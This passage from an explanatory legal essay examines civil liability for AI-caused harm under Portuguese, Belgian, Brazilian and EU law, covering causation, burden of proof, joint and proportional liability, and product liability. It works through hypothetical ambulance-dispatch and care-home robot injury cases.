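Barbosa accepts that, even under strict liability, it can be hard to prove that an algorithm played a part in the injury. She calls this problem factual rather than normative, and traces it to technical opacity and corporate secrecy. In her view, neither the but-for test nor the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test can solve it. Under the NESS test, conduct is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Lawyers use this test when, for example, two fires merge and either alone would have burned down the house.

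Barbosa is right that a causal test cannot supply a missing fact, but an imputation link cannot supply one either, and she offers no specific rule for deciding who should lose when the system's involvement remains uncertain. Some ordinary evidence must still connect the system to the injury. Holding a company liable for every injury its algorithm could have caused, with no evidence that the algorithm was involved, would go too far. An ambulance company, for example, would be liable for late ambulances that its operators had dispatched by hand.

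The EU's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies offered more help with this problem in 2019. In the passages that Barbosa quotes, the group left the victim with the general burden of proving causation but would let courts lighten it in view of:

- how likely it is that the technology at least contributed to the harm
- how likely it is that the harm came either from the technology or from another cause within the same sphere
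- the risk of a known defect, even if its actual effect is not obvious
- how far anyone can trace and understand the technology's processes afterwards
- how far anyone can obtain and understand the data it collected and generated
- the kind and degree of harm, both potential and actual.

The group also recommended reversing the burden of proof when someone breaks a safety rule and the damage is of a kind the rule was meant to prevent. This would produce much the same result as Barbosa's fault route when applied to the ambulance company's use of old records. She criticises the group for still relying on a strict idea of causation. But its factors at least guide a judge when nobody knows whether the system was involved, though some rely on the probabilities she rejects.

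The best evidence will often be a log. It can show whether the system ranked the call, though it may not explain why the ranking was so low. But the log can be hard to obtain. As the Commission acknowledged in its proposal, the AI Act requires records for high-risk systems but gives injured people no right to see them. Article 3 of the proposed directive would have let courts order disclosure and presume a breach of the relevant duty if the defendant refused. Since the proposal was withdrawn, a victim bringing an ordinary fault claim has had to rely on national rules about evidence.

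### Duties that do not apply yet

Barbosa's fault route for AI relies on the AI Act's high-risk duties, which do not yet apply. When she wrote, all the Act's rules were due to apply by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since delayed many of them. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency dispatch, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

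These duties do not apply to systems on the market or in service before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. If the ambulance company started using its system in 2026 and nobody redesigns it, the duty to use suitable data may never apply. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

If the care home's meal robot counts as high-risk machinery, a resident may be able to point to detailed AI duties on its maker but not on the home. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, and the Commission must now add AI requirements to the separate EU rules on machinery by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements and several of the provider's duties, but they need not reflect the deployer's duties in article 26.

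Barbosa's theory does not depend entirely on the AI Act, because duties of care can arise from the activity itself. The Commission likewise noted in 2022 that national law could already require users to choose a suitable system for a task. A Portuguese court hearing the stroke patient's claim today could therefore find that the company breached a general duty of care by ranking emergencies from old records. If the court considered AI dispatch a dangerous activity, it could also presume fault under article 493. But it could not apply article 26 of the AI Act, so it would have to work out what the duty required and which injuries the duty was meant to prevent.

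## Who should pay when many people built, updated and used the system?

In the ambulance case, one company took the shortcut, but several people or businesses usually build, update and use an AI system. Suppose the care home's meal robot knocks a resident down, breaking her hip and causing her €90,000 in losses. This time, three businesses were careless. The developer never tested the robot in narrow corridors, a maintenance firm released an update without trying it out, and the home loaded an old floor plan. Any one of these mistakes alone could have caused the collision, but the robot's records do not show which one did.

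Lawyers call this uncertain alternative causation: several people may each have caused a harm, and nobody can show which one did.

### Everyone is liable who cannot clear themselves

On the traditional Portuguese view, the resident loses because she must prove causation against each defendant, and each can answer that one of the others may have caused the harm. The German Civil Code has an express exception that makes all the participants liable in this situation, but the Portuguese Code does not.

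Barbosa rejects the traditional view. She starts from spheres of risk and responsibility, so she can hold all three businesses jointly and severally liable. Each business breached a duty meant to stop the robot from hurting people, so the injury falls within its sphere. Her own example is a harm that may come from the system's initial programming, later updates or the data it collected.

A defendant can escape liability by proving that the injury did not come from the risk it had taken on, or that it did not come from any breach of duty. The second defence makes sense only where liability rests on fault, so proof of careful work would not help a developer if a statute made it strictly liable.

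Her reason is that those who control a system should bear the burden of its technical opacity. She expects this to make companies less secretive, since they may be able to avoid liability only by opening their files. Under the traditional rule, a company gains by keeping its files closed, because the victim's case then fails for lack of proof.

Suppose the maintenance firm proves that its update never reached this robot. The firm is then not liable, and the resident can claim the whole €90,000 from either the developer or the home. She can also sue both, but she cannot collect more than €90,000 in total.

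If the developer pays, article 497 of the Civil Code lets it recover part of the money from the home. The shares depend on each party's fault and its consequences, and the law presumes that both were equally at fault. Under that presumption, the developer would recover €45,000. If a court found the developer's fault twice as serious as the home's, the developer would recover €30,000. If the home were bankrupt, the developer would bear the whole loss and the resident would keep her compensation.

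If the maintenance firm had not cleared itself, each business would have ended up paying €30,000. Because the firm did clear itself, the other two each pay €15,000 more, so they have good reason to challenge its evidence.

### A more conventional route to the same result

In a chapter of *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (Antunes, Freitas and colleagues, 2024), Ana Taveira da Fonseca, Elsa Vaz de Sequeira and Luís Barreto Xavier, of the Catholic University of Portugal, also favour joint and several liability. They still require possible causation, because without any causal requirement a court could hold someone liable whose conduct could never have produced the harm. Each defendant must have acted unlawfully and with fault, in a way capable of causing the whole damage. The danger of the act justifies liability, since the defendant may not have caused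 the result.

If the home's only mistake had been to give the robot the wrong menu, the home would not be liable, because a wrong menu cannot make a robot collide with anyone. Barbosa would reach the same answer by asking what the breached duty was for.

Fonseca, Sequeira and Xavier reject the view of some legal writers that this kind of liability should be limited to people who acted close together in time and place, or in similar ways. Those conditions would cover two strangers who fire at the same victim, but not the case of a person who may have caught HIV from either a contaminated transfusion or an infected partner, and the three see no reason to protect that person less. The limits would make even less sense for AI, where programmers and users may work years and continents apart.

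Fonseca and her colleagues also favour presuming that each contribution was capable of causing the harm, since victims cannot be expected to know how the system works. In practice this is very close to Barbosa's position, but the two differ when one of the parties that may have caused the harm is blameless. Suppose the update did reach the robot, and the maintenance firm proves that it had tested the update with all due care. For Barbosa, only the maintenance firm escapes liability, so the developer and the home still owe €90,000. Fonseca and her colleagues require every party that may have caused the harm to have been at fault, and accept that one party's excuse may release the others. The developer and the home could then escape as well, because the injury may have come from an update for which nobody was to blame.

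Barbosa's rule protects the resident better here, but it is harder to defend because two businesses would pay in full for an injury that may have been nobody's fault.

### Paying in proportion to likelihood

Belgium has chosen a different solution. Book 6 of its new Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2025, covers cases in which several people's similar acts exposed the victim to the same risk and nobody can tell which act caused the damage. Under article 6.23, each person pays in proportion to the likelihood that their act was the cause. Anyone who proves that their act was not the cause pays nothing.

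Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that the robot's original program caused the collision, a 25% chance that the update did, and a 25% chance that the floor plan did. Once the maintenance firm proves that its update never reached the robot, the developer's share rises to two thirds and the home's to one third. The resident's position then depends on the rule and on who has money:

| Rule | If both can pay | If the home is bankrupt |
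|---|---|---|
| Traditional Portuguese view | Nothing | Nothing |
| Joint and several liability | €90,000 from either | €90,000 from the developer |
| Belgian proportional liability | €60,000 from the developer and €30,000 from the home | €60,000 from the developer |

A Belgian court would first have to decide whether writing a program and loading a floor plan are "similar acts", which is not obvious.

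Article 6.22 applies the same idea to a single defendant whose fault may have made no difference. In the ambulance example, each of the 100 patients would therefore receive a fifth of their loss.

Under proportional liability, defendants pay for roughly the harm they cause over many cases. But courts need figures to divide liability, and if the system is opaque, there may be no sound basis for choosing 50% over 30%. Fonseca, Sequeira and Xavier object to dividing the claim because the people behind an AI system may be scattered around the world, and a victim who wanted full compensation would have to find and sue every one of them. A business that helped to build the system can find the others more easily than the victim can.

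### Is it fair to pay for someone else's harm?

The obvious objection to joint liability is that one of the two businesses, the developer or the home, did not harm the resident, yet each may have to pay €45,000, or even €90,000 if the other is bankrupt. Barbosa rejects the idea that people should be liable only for what they caused. Each business created a danger it had a duty to prevent, the injury is of the kind that the duty concerned, and each had the chance to clear itself. The resident's position also supports Barbosa's view, because she is the only one who did nothing wrong, and she must bear the uncertainty if the defendants do not.

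The reply works well against the developer, which could have designed the robot to keep better records, but less well against the home. The home decides where the robot goes but cannot look inside the software, so it may have to pay for opacity it does not control.

Article 497 offers a partial remedy. A court could let the resident recover full damages from either business, then make the developer bear more of the final cost because its fault was greater or because its program was the more likely cause. The second reason would stretch the article, which refers to the consequences of each person's fault, since nobody knows whose fault caused the injury. But it need not conflict with Barbosa's theory. She objects to using probability to decide whether an injury belongs to someone's sphere, and by this stage the court has already decided that.

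### When a hacker uses a door that someone left open

In other cases everyone knows what happened, but the harm resulted from more than one person's conduct. Suppose the home ignores a warning to change the robot's factory password, and a hacker logs in and drives the robot into the resident. Neither the home's carelessness nor the hacker's actions would have injured the resident alone. Barbosa calls this necessary cumulative causation.

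Both the hacker and the home meet the but-for test. As with the hacked car, the home is liable alongside the hacker under Barbosa's comparison of spheres, because it had a duty to keep intruders out. The resident can claim her €90,000 from the home. If the hacker is found, the home can then try to recover most of it from him, since his fault was far greater.

Deciding how many other businesses should join them is harder. The developer may have given every robot the same password, and another company may run the servers through which the hacker connected. Barbosa accepts that such businesses can form "technological units", but urges particular care in deciding when people who depend on one another share a single sphere of responsibility.

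The EU's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a version of this idea in 2019. Its proposal covered businesses that cooperate, under a contract or something similar, to supply parts of one "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that some part caused the damage but not which part, all the businesses should be jointly and severally liable. To identify a unit, the group considered whether the businesses marketed the parts together, how much the parts depended on one another technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination was.

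Barbosa's caution is sensible, because nearly every part of an AI system depends on the others. If technical dependence were enough to create a shared sphere of responsibility, the company that made the robot's wheels might have to pay for harm caused by a problem with the home's password. The case for a shared sphere is much stronger if the developer and the server company sell the robot together as one service. Barbosa offers no test of her own for telling these situations apart.

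### Why prefer strict liability if fault matters more?

So far we have assumed that at least one business was careless. If none was, the resident must rely on strict liability, which exists in Portugal only where a statute provides for it.

Barbosa thinks fault liability is morally superior to strict liability because it better fulfills the purpose of law. This follows from her view of people as free beings who must answer for how they treat one another. Strict liability applies without a judgment of fault, so it cannot serve all the purposes that liability normally serves. It also tends to come with caps on compensation, which may leave victims uncompensated for part of their loss.

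Barbosa supports strict liability for harm caused by AI. *Autonomous Systems and Tort Law* lists grounds that can justify it, including the type and extent of the damage, the difficulty of proving fault and the importance of the values at stake. She thinks these grounds apply to AI because a system can cause damage by acting autonomously. She accepts strict liability for this practical reason, but does not hold a defendant liable merely for having caused damage.

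Fonseca, Sequeira and Xavier agree that AI needs its own strict liability regime, and explain why the existing ones are a poor fit. The rules on animals and motor vehicles place liability on the person who uses the source of danger. Applied to AI, they would make users liable but not the people who design, train and update the system, who know most about it. The three authors would distinguish the danger built into a system from the danger of choosing to use it in a particular setting. If the harm comes from both, creators and users should be jointly liable. If it comes from only one, only that side should pay.

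### The European Parliament's operator scheme

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would have put liability on "operators". A front-end operator was anyone who had some control over a risk connected with the system and benefited from its use, as the care home does. A back-end operator was anyone who continuously defined the technology's features and supplied data and essential support, as the developer might.

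Under the proposal, operators of listed high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, with force majeure as their only defence. Operators of other systems would have been presumed at fault, but could have rebutted this by showing, for example, that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and kept it updated. Neither group could have escaped liability by blaming the system's autonomy.

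If a third party, such as a hacker, had interfered with a system that was not high-risk, the proposal would also have made the operator pay when the third party could not be traced or had no money. Barbosa describes this as strict liability for another person's act and as an exception to the scheme's general approach of assigning risks.

She thought the scheme was an important step because it weighed the risks of different kinds of system and assigned them to particular people. She also welcomed a rule that reduced compensation when victims had contributed to their own harm, which fits her comparison of spheres. But she thought the scheme was loosely drafted on unlawfulness and barely covered causation. Fonseca, Sequeira and Xavier found it unclear whether the scheme's joint liability for operators applied when nobody knew which of them had caused the damage. They also objected to limiting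 strict liability to high-risk systems, because a patient badly hurt in a medical procedure that used AI could be left without compensation.

In 2022 the Commission preferred a fault-based directive, which it has since withdrawn. It said that national legal traditions differed and that the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely available.

### Brazil's bill

Barbosa preferred article 27 of Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, as it stood when she wrote. It would make suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable. For other systems, it would presume fault and put the burden of proof on the defendant. Defendants could avoid liability by proving that they had not marketed, used or profited from the system, or that the harm came entirely from the victim, a third party or an external chance event.

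Barbosa objects to a phrase that would limit strict liability to the extent of each defendant's "participation in the damage". She points out that a defendant may not have participated at all in the causal sense, and that nobody may be able to tell how much each contributed. The resident in the care home would face this problem. Under strict liability she would not have to prove fault, but if she had to prove the developer's share before it owed her anything, she might still get nothing. A court could avoid this by using the phrase only to divide the cost among defendants after one of them had paid her.

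The wording may change before the bill becomes law, because the Senate has passed it but the Chamber of Deputies has not. In June 2026, Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) that the Chamber was still preparing its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that on 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached.

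### What the new product liability rules settle

The EU has adopted strict liability for one group of defendants through *Diretiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive on defective products. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. The law firm Morais Leitão, in *New rules on product liability* (2024), explains that the directive covers digital goods, adds new liable parties and introduces presumptions that defendants can rebut.

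Lawyers doubted whether software alone was a product under the 1985 rules, which made producers liable only for defects that existed when they put the product on the market. The new directive expressly includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Manufacturers remain liable for later defects that arise from updates within their control, including updates they authorise others to supply.

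This would simplify the resident's claim if the robot were new enough. If the developer had authorised the maintenance firm's updates, she could sue the developer without showing whether the original program or an update had made the robot defective. She could also ask the court to presume causation if technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove and she showed that the causal link was likely.

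But the directive does not make the care home liable merely for using the robot. If the old floor plan caused the collision, the robot may not have been defective. The directive provides for joint liability among businesses that are liable for the same damage, but it has no rule for choosing between a possibly defective product and a possibly careless user. It also leaves some kinds of harm to national law. For example, a job applicant rejected by biased recruitment software cannot claim under the directive for the discrimination.

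Portugal already has a strict-liability product law alongside its general liability rules, according to Uría Menéndez's *Portugal. Product Regulation and Liability*. Transposing the directive can do little to close these gaps, because member states may not make its rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it. Portugal could pass a separate law making operators of AI systems strictly liable, since the directive does not affect claims based on something other than a defect. Without such a law, the resident's claim against the home depends on fault.
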